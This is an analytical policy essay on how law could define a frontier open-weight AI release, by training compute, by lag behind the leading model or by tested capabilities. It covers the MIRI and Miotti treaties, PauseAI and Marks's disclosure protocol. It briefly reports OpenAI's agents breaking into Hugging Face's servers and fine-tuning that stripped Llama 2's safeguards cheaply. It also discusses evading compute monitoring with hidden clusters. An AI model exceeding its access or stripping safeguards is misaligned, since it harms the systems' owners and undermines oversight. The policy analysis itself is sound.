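# Defining a frontier open-weight release: training compute, distance from the leading model, or tested dangerous capabilities

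## Open weights, training compute and the three ways to draw the line

An open-weight release is the publication of a trained AI model's parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have all released models this way. Other developers keep their models closed, so people can use those models only through a service that the developer or a hosting company runs. Nobody can take back a published model, so some people want governments to forbid the riskiest open-weight releases, which they usually call "frontier" releases.

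The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* defines the frontier as whatever AI systems are the most advanced at a given time. A law needs a more precise definition, because a company has to be able to tell whether the law covers its model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a rule on frontier models that didn't define the term would have an unacceptably uncertain scope. People have proposed defining a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, by how it compares with the best current models, or by tests of what it can help someone do. These definitions can give different results for the same model, and a regulator cannot apply all of them at once.

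### What a release hands over

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. They hold what the model has learned. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control how you deal with the helper while others let you take it home.

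Many people call open-weight models open source, usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and few conditions on its use. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, and Meta attaches a restrictive licence to its Llama models. The distinction matters little for a rule on dangerous releases, because someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore the licence and doesn't need the training data.

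Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine without sending data to anyone. Researchers can also study its internals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further, to suit a minority language or the drafting of contracts. None of this requires the developer's permission, and the developer will not normally know about it. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed Claude models had blocked their reverse engineering as a suspected attack.

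Fine-tuning can also strip out safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Fine-tuning on ordinary, benign data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among accident risks. Microsoft and NVIDIA favour open weights but concede in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports. Closed models have weaknesses too, and researchers have removed protections from one through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. But the provider of a closed model can still watch for misuse and shut accounts, as Anthropic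 did in 2026 with users whose activity could have supported biological weapons work.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but deletion does not affect copies on private disks or other sites. A company that runs a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people switch. The developer therefore decides only once whether to release a given model, and cannot reliably undo a mistaken release.

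### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.) *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, defines training compute as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system, excluding failed runs and abandoned prototypes.

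One way to estimate it starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved

NVIDIA's H100 chip, which is used to train many large models, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them together perform at most about 1.58 × 10^16. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 730 days. No real run sustains the theoretical peak, because chips wait for memory and for one another. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of it. At 50 per cent the 16 chips would need four years, and at 30 per cent nearly seven.

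The 16-H100 limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues reason that such a cluster would take impractically long to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. They also estimate two years, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the H100's speed, and 50 per cent of peak speed, so the two assumptions cancel. By contrast, a big company running 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

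The other method counts the operations directly. For a standard language model the rule of thumb is

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed in training

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each parameter when the model reads a token, times three, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs twice as much as the reading. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, where only part of the network handles each token, only the active part enters the sum, so a model can have an enormous number of parameters and a fairly modest training compute.

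Both methods need facts that developers often don't disclose. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, with 90 per cent confidence bounds of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the least certain class because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and duration. An estimate of 10^25 FLOP in that class could mean anything from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, a range that includes the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 and the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 that European and American rules have used. Even a factor of 3 can change which side of a limit a model falls on. Scher and colleagues put OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24, and three times that figure is 1.5 × 10^25, above a limit of 10^25.

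When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. This is a sensible way to make an estimate, but it would be awkward to use in law because an official relying on it would be judging the model's abilities rather than its compute. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

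A developer has its own logs, which remove most of this uncertainty, but it still needs to know which compute to count. Epoch AI, for example, records fine-tuning separately from the main run, while the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit on further training of models that existed before the treaty.

### Three lines, and when each one can bite

A compute line is a fixed threshold of training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

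A relative line depends on a model's rank or on how far it trails the leader. China's draft export rules of October 2026 include such a test, which covers models ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

A capability line depends on what a model can help someone do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 described one in words, covering models that could pose a serious security risk by, for instance, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical or biological weapons. The order counted a model even if its developer had added safeguards, which is the right approach for open weights because anyone can retrain them.

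None of these three examples bans an open-weight release. The European line triggers extra duties, the Chinese one would trigger export controls, and the American order called for companies to report to the government. A ban would use the same kind of measure but attach a different consequence to it.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and means to publish the weights. If the line is set at 10^25 FLOP, the company can tell before training that the model will cross it, by applying the multiplication above to its own plans. The Institute for Law & AI counts this among the main advantages of using compute. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by capability, but use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

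Under a relative line, the company can't know whether its release is covered until it is ready to publish, because that depends on what others have released by then. If three stronger models come out the week before, the same weights may drop from eighth place to eleventh and no longer be covered. The company could estimate its rank in advance, but it would have to predict its rivals' releases as well as its own model's performance.

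A line based on tested dangerous capabilities is the last of the three that can be applied, because the company must first finish the model and then test it. Asking the model ordinary questions is not enough when others will modify the weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine what it could do after malicious fine-tuning, so testers must first try to make the model more dangerous. By then the company has already paid to develop the model and has a strong reason to want it to pass.

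### Forbidding training and forbidding release

The same compute threshold can be used to restrict either training or the release of weights. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, whether or not the developer plans to release the weights, so it prevents open-weight releases only by preventing the models from being trained. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, many of them with public weights, and they accept that no treaty could stop people using the models they have already downloaded. They aim instead to prevent large-scale further training of those models.

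A release ban, by contrast, lets a company train any model and sell access to it, and prohibits only publishing the weights. Such a rule does little to address concerns about a model escaping human control or about the power of the company that owns it. It also leaves the weights on a server where they could be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

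Release bans and training limits also differ in how they can be enforced. Everyone can see a breach of a release ban immediately, but by then it is too late to do anything about the model. A secret training run is much harder to find, but inspectors who find one can stop it before it finishes, which is why so many pages of the MIRI draft are about tracking chips.

A compute line can be used to regulate either training or release. A capability line fits release much better, because testers need a model to test. The closest equivalent for training is an inspection partway through. For permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft would let an international body examine intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities.

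### Who wants which rule

Pause advocates want to halt the training of more powerful general AI until someone can show it is safe. Their compute limits, such as MIRI's 10^24 or the 10^25 that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes to the campaign group PauseAI, are proposals about training, and it is a mistake to quote them as proposals about open weights.

Another group of safety researchers would allow open-weight releases below some threshold of danger. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers in which developers earn openness by demonstrating safety. The Singapore Consensus notes that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. Outside the safety field, the Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish more weights to compete with China,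 but only after each model passes independent risk evaluations.

Some oppose any limit set in advance. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights; Anthropic did not sign, though it also opposed blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is the greater danger because of its cost to innovation and liberty. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a more provisional view in 2024, finding that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommending that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act later.

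Most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, Scott Alexander, a blogger close to that movement, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* a month after the companies' letter. He said a few had proposed policies that open-weight AI could not survive, but had presented this as collateral damage. He knew of no organisation that focused mainly on opposing open weights, and asked readers to correct him if they knew of one.

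## The case for a limit on training compute

Pause advocates favour a compute limit mainly because governments can apply it before a dangerous model exists. A company decides how much compute to use before it starts training. Nobody can find out what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then a thief could steal it or an employee could publish it. MIRI, in a post explaining the numbers in its draft treaty, says a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once created.

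Scher and colleagues give further reasons not to wait until a model shows alarming abilities. Their treaty relies on monitoring large training runs. If somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to police its use, which would be harder and more intrusive. During the wait, companies would keep buying chips, and governments might start building secret data centres. Open weights make policing use much harder, because people run those models on machines that inspectors don't know about.

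A company might offer to forecast its model's abilities instead. Developers already fit "scaling laws" to small experiments to predict how a bigger run will turn out. But the laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next word in unseen text, and MIRI points out that someone would still have to work out what a given loss means for real abilities. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. MIRI accepts that more compute generally makes models more capable, but it doesn't think anyone can turn that into a prediction precise enough to rely on.

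### PauseAI's definition

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants a worldwide pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, unless someone can guarantee their safety. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and relations between the two have broken down, so the position of one is not evidence of the other's.) In the version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if any one of these is true:

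- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training used more than 10^25 FLOP;
- people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

The parameter test adds little for an ordinary language model. Under the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, a model with 10^12 parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens, which is little text for a model that size. The test matters more for mixture-of-experts models, which can have more than 10^12 parameters but take less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

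GPT-4, the reference point for PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP, probably exceeds that limit. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025 and that GPT-4 was the first. If that is right, the limit is a round number slightly below GPT-4's training compute, not a measurement of it. This would make little practical difference to a pause on new training.

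PauseAI's test of expected capabilities could catch a model that stays under the other two limits because its developer trained it efficiently. It depends on a forecast, and MIRI doubts that anyone can make reliable ones. But the forecast PauseAI needs is much easier than the kind MIRI has in mind, since a company generally knows whether it is trying to beat GPT-4, a model from 2023. PauseAI doesn't say whose expectation would count if the company and the regulator disagreed. As methods improve, developers can exceed GPT-4 with smaller and smaller training runs, so over time this test would cover many models that the other two miss.

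Under PauseAI's separate rules on deployment, an international agency would have to approve each deployment, after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities and found none. The agency would also approve new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example, which is a thousandth of the size in its definition of "more powerful than GPT-4". PauseAI warns against relying entirely on tests, so it wants limits on training as well.

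PauseAI's proposal doesn't mention open weights, but publishing a model's weights is one way of deploying it, so an agency could reasonably require the same tests before publication. PauseAI also expects its compute limit to become ineffective, because people may eventually be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. For that reason it suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving chips.

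### MIRI's thresholds

The MIRI draft lets anyone train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a country must notify the treaty's technical body in advance and give it the code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the data centre. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, so that a developer can't use the run to test forbidden new algorithms.

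The draft prohibits training above 10^24, though the technical body may grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 on post-training, which means training a model further after its main run. It also counts any new training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

The draft makes these limits harder to evade in two ways. It counts the larger of the actual number of operations and their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer can't lower the total by switching number formats. It also presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence, so a government doesn't have to prove intent.

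MIRI describes the numbers as its current best guess, and its 2026 summary keeps them. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same numbers but a new international agency in place of the US-Chinese coalition. That version is also more lenient, because a run can go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days or ask for more time.

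Under the US-Chinese version, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto. So if an unexpected discovery made 10^24 FLOP dangerous and the head lowered the limit, the change would last only thirty days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

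### Why 10^24

MIRI's main reason for such a low limit is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. It admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to produce a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even for someone who has secretly done forbidden research.

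Uncertainty about how much training compute is dangerous is a good argument against continuing at full speed, but it doesn't determine where to set the limit. Someone with no idea where the danger begins has as much reason to stop at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^24. MIRI chose not to go lower because it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, and it says that setting the limit too low would waste a huge amount of value. The choice of 10^24 is therefore a judgement about how much benefit to give up for safety, and someone who shared MIRI's uncertainty but valued new models more could defend a higher limit.

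Algorithmic progress gives a more definite reason. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one to two years after its proposal, and on the estimate it uses, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would do what took 9 × 10^24 at the start. That is more than Scher and colleagues estimate for gpt-oss-120b or for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24). A limit that looked well below the frontier when MIRI proposed it could therefore allow models better than both by the time it applied. MIRI thinks recent progress has been faster than threefold a year, in which case the limit would allow even more capable models.

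Once it takes effect, the draft treaty would try to stop this drift by banning research into more efficient training, including its publication. Without that ban, the limit would weaken quickly. After four more years at the same rate, about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would achieve what 10^24 achieved at the start, and on MIRI's assumptions 16 H100s could do that much computation in nine days. No government could realistically find every group of 16 chips. Anyone who adopts MIRI's limit without the research ban would have to lower it repeatedly and eventually stop relying on it.

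Ease of monitoring, by contrast, favours a higher limit. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on 10^24. It gives this consideration little weight, though it concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Its proposal does ensure that ordinary users won't break the rules by accident, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach even 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins.

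Clusters of just under 100 H100s look like a weak point. On the draft's assumptions about speed, 90 H100s would finish a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about 130 days. Under the treaty text, countries have 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100s, but according to an appendix, finding those with 16 to 100 may take up to two years. A group that hid its chips could finish the run well before inspectors arrived, although it would have to avoid whistleblowers and tracing through sales records.

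### What the proposals say about published weights

No article of the MIRI draft forbids publishing a model's weights, so a company could publish any model it was allowed to train. The technical body may test such models, but it would use the results to decide whether to change the thresholds, and the draft gives it no explicit power to block a release. For models that already exist, the draft relies on its 10^23 limit to prevent large modifications.

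That limit would not stop anyone removing a model's safeguards. MIRI puts the cost of a run of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars, so the $200 that Lermen and colleagues needed to remove the safeguards from Llama 2-Chat would buy roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the amount at which monitoring would begin under the draft. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, so this is not a contradiction, but the limit would do little for a government mainly worried that someone will use a published model to help make a weapon. Scher and colleagues touch on that worry only in a list of preparatory steps, where they suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and for testing related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

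An earlier treaty draft, Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), goes much further. It would have countries prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Miotti's summary mentions only development, but the treaty article would also cover publishing weights, which transfers the model, and keeping a copy on a disk. It has no exception for models that people already have.

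Many of the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 have public weights. If Miotti's article had applied then, ordinary researchers and hobbyists would have held prohibited systems, and governments would have had no practical way to find most of the copies. His emergency provisions require countries to be able to stop a dangerous model from spreading, but his example, withdrawing access through the developer's service, only works if the model is closed.

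Miotti also sets a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, above which anyone developing or using a system must show that they are following appropriate safeguards. He calls both figures imperfect proxies for capability, expects that they will have to be lowered as algorithms improve, and provides for a review at least once a year. Countries could add other criteria, including benchmark scores and the presence of dangerous capabilities. He counts only 32-bit operations and, unlike the MIRI draft, doesn't say how to treat the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

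The clearest compute limit on release itself is in the Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, written for the 2024 meeting in Seoul. It proposes that governments prohibit open-sourcing models trained on 10^25 FLOP or more. It would regulate those models as high-risk but not generally forbid training them, so a company could still build one and sell access to it. The Centre's later *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers instead of a single cut-off.

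In its 2024 recommendations, the Centre argues that training an advanced model takes a lot of money and expertise, while misusing one can be cheap once the code and weights are public. It names persuasion, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the dangers. It expects the ban to leave most research on open models unaffected because that research generally uses smaller models. That claim depends on researchers continuing to use smaller models, but the models they use will grow as training gets cheaper.

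The Centre chose 10^25 to mark the "unknown frontier", its term for the range where nobody yet knows how capable or safe the models are. It says governments should raise the limit if people come to regard models at that level as safe, but also that they should periodically lower it as algorithms and hardware improve. Both can be right, since experience with a class of models is a reason to relax the limit and rising capability per FLOP is a reason to tighten it. But a regulator could have both reasons at once, and the Centre doesn't say how to weigh them.

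### Forbidding models that are not yet dangerous

MIRI would prefer to limit training by capability, and it says today's frontier models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It doesn't define that sense, though its stated goal is to stop anyone training a superintelligence or "otherwise unacceptably dangerous AI". This position seems awkward, because the draft would forbid new models weaker than ones that MIRI itself doesn't consider dangerous.

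MIRI replies that it hopes the unacceptable level lies above the best existing models, but nobody knows how far above, so it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. It also says tests are a poor guide to what current models can do, partly because testers often fail to bring out a model's full abilities. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models could give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI finds it plausible that AI systems could do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years. If that ability spread widely, MIRI's ban on research would be much harder to verify. MIRI made this assessment soon after publishing the draft in November 2025, so its remark that frontier models aren't yet dangerous may not hold for models released since.

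The reply works best as a claim about future methods. The 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are decent evidence that this much compute was safe, in MIRI's sense, with the algorithms of their day, but weak evidence about what it will produce with the algorithms of 2027 or 2028. This justifies stopping new training while leaving old models in use, as the MIRI draft does, but it does not support Miotti's ban on possessing old models.

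The argument for a compute limit is less convincing when a company wants to repeat an old recipe. Suppose a developer proposes a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP using only published methods and data from 2024, and the resulting model would probably be no better than models anyone can already download. There is little of the uncertainty that justifies the ban, and inspectors could check the code against the approved list. The draft still forbids the run unless the technical body grants an exception. MIRI could fairly answer that a simple ceiling is easier to enforce than judging each recipe, but that answer concerns enforcement rather than the danger of the model.

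Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent. It set limits on warships so low that the signatories had to scrap dozens of them, which shows that governments have accepted limits below what they already had. But a published model can't be scrapped like a ship, because nobody can collect every copy. Under a similar limit on training compute, new developers would have to stay below a level that anyone with an old download could already use.

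One reader of MIRI's post objected on political grounds that the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Those laws impose duties on developers but don't prohibit training, so MIRI is asking for a much harsher rule on much smaller models. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis, and the reader suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility. Another reader thought it possible to build a superintelligence with as little as 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. If so, no compute limit could be enforced, and a treaty would need some other basis.

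MIRI's central argument, that testing comes too late because the dangerous model already exists, also doesn't apply easily to a ban on release alone. When a company asks to publish a model's weights, the model already exists, and there is still time to test it before anyone outside has a copy. To defend the Centre for Future Generations' limit of 10^25 FLOP over a test of capabilities, one would have to argue that the tests miss too much, or that companies need to know the rule before they pay for training.

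## The case for a limit relative to the leading model

A limit on training compute weakens as methods improve, unless somebody keeps lowering it. A limit relative to the leading model adjusts automatically, because it depends on what the best model can do when a company wants to release its own. Unlike a compute limit, it also takes into account whether anyone already has a stronger model and can use it to prepare.

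A limit relative to the leading model needs a reference that changes as the leading model improves. PauseAI's reference, GPT-4, is fixed, so a rule based on it is really a capability threshold set at GPT-4's level. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B reached 129 in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 came out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* likewise finds, on a separate benchmark, that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. By August 2025 OpenAI had published gpt-oss-20b, which scores 137 and took about a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute. A rule against open models better than GPT-4 would now cover models that cost well under a million dollars to train, by MIRI's estimate of compute costs.

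### Too close to publish, or far enough behind

Responding to critics of a licensing proposal from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Thomas Larsen said he personally thought it dangerous to publish models at the current frontier. He wanted to stop such releases from raising the capability of openly available models. The group planned to exempt existing open models. It defined frontier AI broadly but offered a fast-track exemption for clearly harmless models.

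The argument for a relative limit is strongest when a new open-weight model matches the leading model, because nobody has a better model to help find out what the new one can do or to defend against it. Closed providers have also had little time to see how people misuse models of that strength.

Sam Marks used a model's distance behind the leading model as a reason to permit its open release. In *Thoughts on open source AI*, a late 2023 post that he said he only about half endorsed, he imagines a world where the best open model always trails the best closed one by two years. The closed model is used throughout the economy and monitors for attacks, and the open model isn't capable enough to do significant harm without the closed one catching it. Marks argues that people are safe from the open model as long as they can trust the closed one.

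He takes his procedure from cryptography. A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used scheme normally tells the affected parties, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the attack. Google allowed 90 days after it broke SHA-1, a common method of fingerprinting data. Marks would apply something similar to a model's dangerous abilities:

1. Evaluators look for significant new harms that the model could cause if published. They can fine-tune it, connect it to other tools and let it call on the best closed model, because its eventual users could do all of that.
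2. They disclose what they find to the government, an outside monitor or the people at risk.
3. The developer works with those people until society can withstand everyone having the model. If it writes expert phishing emails, for example, there must be a widely available tool that reliably detects them.
4. The developer publishes the weights.

Unlike the cryptographer, the developer can't set a deadline. If the model could cause a catastrophe and a defence takes ten years to build, the developer waits ten years. Marks sees that this lets everyone else delay, and suggests fining companies that do.

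Under this protocol, lagging behind closed models is not enough to make an open release legal, but it makes the third step achievable. A stronger closed model could, for instance, screen orders at DNA synthesis companies for materials that could be used to start a pandemic. If open models overtook closed ones, Marks says, the protocol would amount to a ban on models that can cause significant new harms they can't also reliably prevent.

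### Whether the protocol amounts to a ban

Marks thinks it is a reasonable guess that within a few years the best models could cause major catastrophes if published, and that nobody could fix the weaknesses in time, even with AI help. In that case, he says, his protocol would be "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If progress towards dangerous abilities is slower, as many supporters of open models expect, developers would evaluate their models and publish them. He likes that the rule gives each side what it wants if that side's prediction is right.

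A commenter on the post argued that requiring proof that a release creates no new harms would effectively ban releasing even models far behind the frontier. The commenter said the range of possible new harms is so wide, especially when evaluators must consider fine-tuning and outside tools, that nobody could show there were none. Too many people publish models, including modified versions of other people's, for evaluators to examine them all, and nobody outside the developer has a reason to strengthen their systems or to certify that a release can go ahead.

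Marks replied that he meant the protocol for foundation models, the large general models that others build on, and that a regulator could probably identify them by a threshold of training compute. This deals with the thousands of small modified versions. It doesn't help the developer of a large model who must prove that no new harm exists, or who needs approval from people with nothing to gain by giving it. The protocol would also need the compute threshold to decide who has to follow it.

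Another commenter feared that the protocol would be too weak because developers would announce a plan to protect society within four years, then push for release when the time was up even though the protection was not in place.

Marks's main doubt is whether evaluators can anticipate every harm. The evaluators would have much the same tools as the millions of people who would later download the model. A published model might also be harmless when used with today's best closed model but dangerous when used with next year's, even if its developer had followed every step.

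### The rule as a formula

Marks never specifies how large a lag should be. A legislature that wanted a simple relative line would have to choose a score, a date and a number of months. Let B(u) be the highest score of any model released by date u. A developer may then publish a model with score s at date t if

s ≤ B(t − L)

where L is the required lag in months. If L is 6, the model may be as good as the best model of six months earlier. A larger L makes the rule stricter.

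Epoch AI's index can supply the scores. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only comparisons between models mean anything. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI finds. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September 2026, leads with 167. The record holders before it give these limits:

| Date of release | Limit if L = 6 | Limit if L = 12 |
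|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 September 2026 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
| 5 September to 6 October | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
| 7 to 22 October | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) |
| 23 October to 17 November | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) |

The limit moves in jumps. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 157.3. Under a six-month rule, a company couldn't have published a model with that score on 4 September but could have done so the next day. The company would have known about the change in advance, because the limit for the next six months depends on models that are already out, whereas it would get no such warning under a rank test.

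A model's own score is uncertain even after testing. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which includes both of September's limits. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results come in, so old scores change. It gave GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 in its May 2026 analysis and 161.7 in September. The difference is enough to move the limit for late October by more than two points. A law would have to specify one frozen version of the index and who updates it.

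The law could instead require a gap in points, so that an open model must score at least, say, 8 points below the leader. That version works badly when the top score jumps. Astra raised the record from 162.5 to 167, so the limit for open models would have risen from 154.5 to 159 on the day it came out, before defenders had done anything with it. Under a lag in months, the limit wouldn't rise until those months had passed. But if the leading companies stopped improving their models, a six-month rule would let open models catch up fully after six months. One commenter on Marks's post worried that closed developers might pause because they can't make their models safe, while open models keep advancing.

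### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. To judge significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

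Four months is a generous figure for open models, because a model that wins 5 per cent of the time is probably still worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The formula above compares scores directly, so six months is the relevant figure. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

These averages include the weeks after an open model's release, as the frontier advances, so a new open model's lag is usually shorter than the average on the day it overtakes the previous best open model. A rule with L = 6 would therefore have delayed many of the best open releases, and L = 12 would have delayed them much longer.

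The lag also depends on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model to score as high was Gemini 3 Pro, released almost seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different composite of benchmarks and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, released only 3.4 months before it. GLM-5.2 would therefore have fallen within a six-month limit on the second index but not on the first.

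*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months in AISI's own hacking tests. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the leader in hacking even when it was new, so on that test V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the leading model.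 AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

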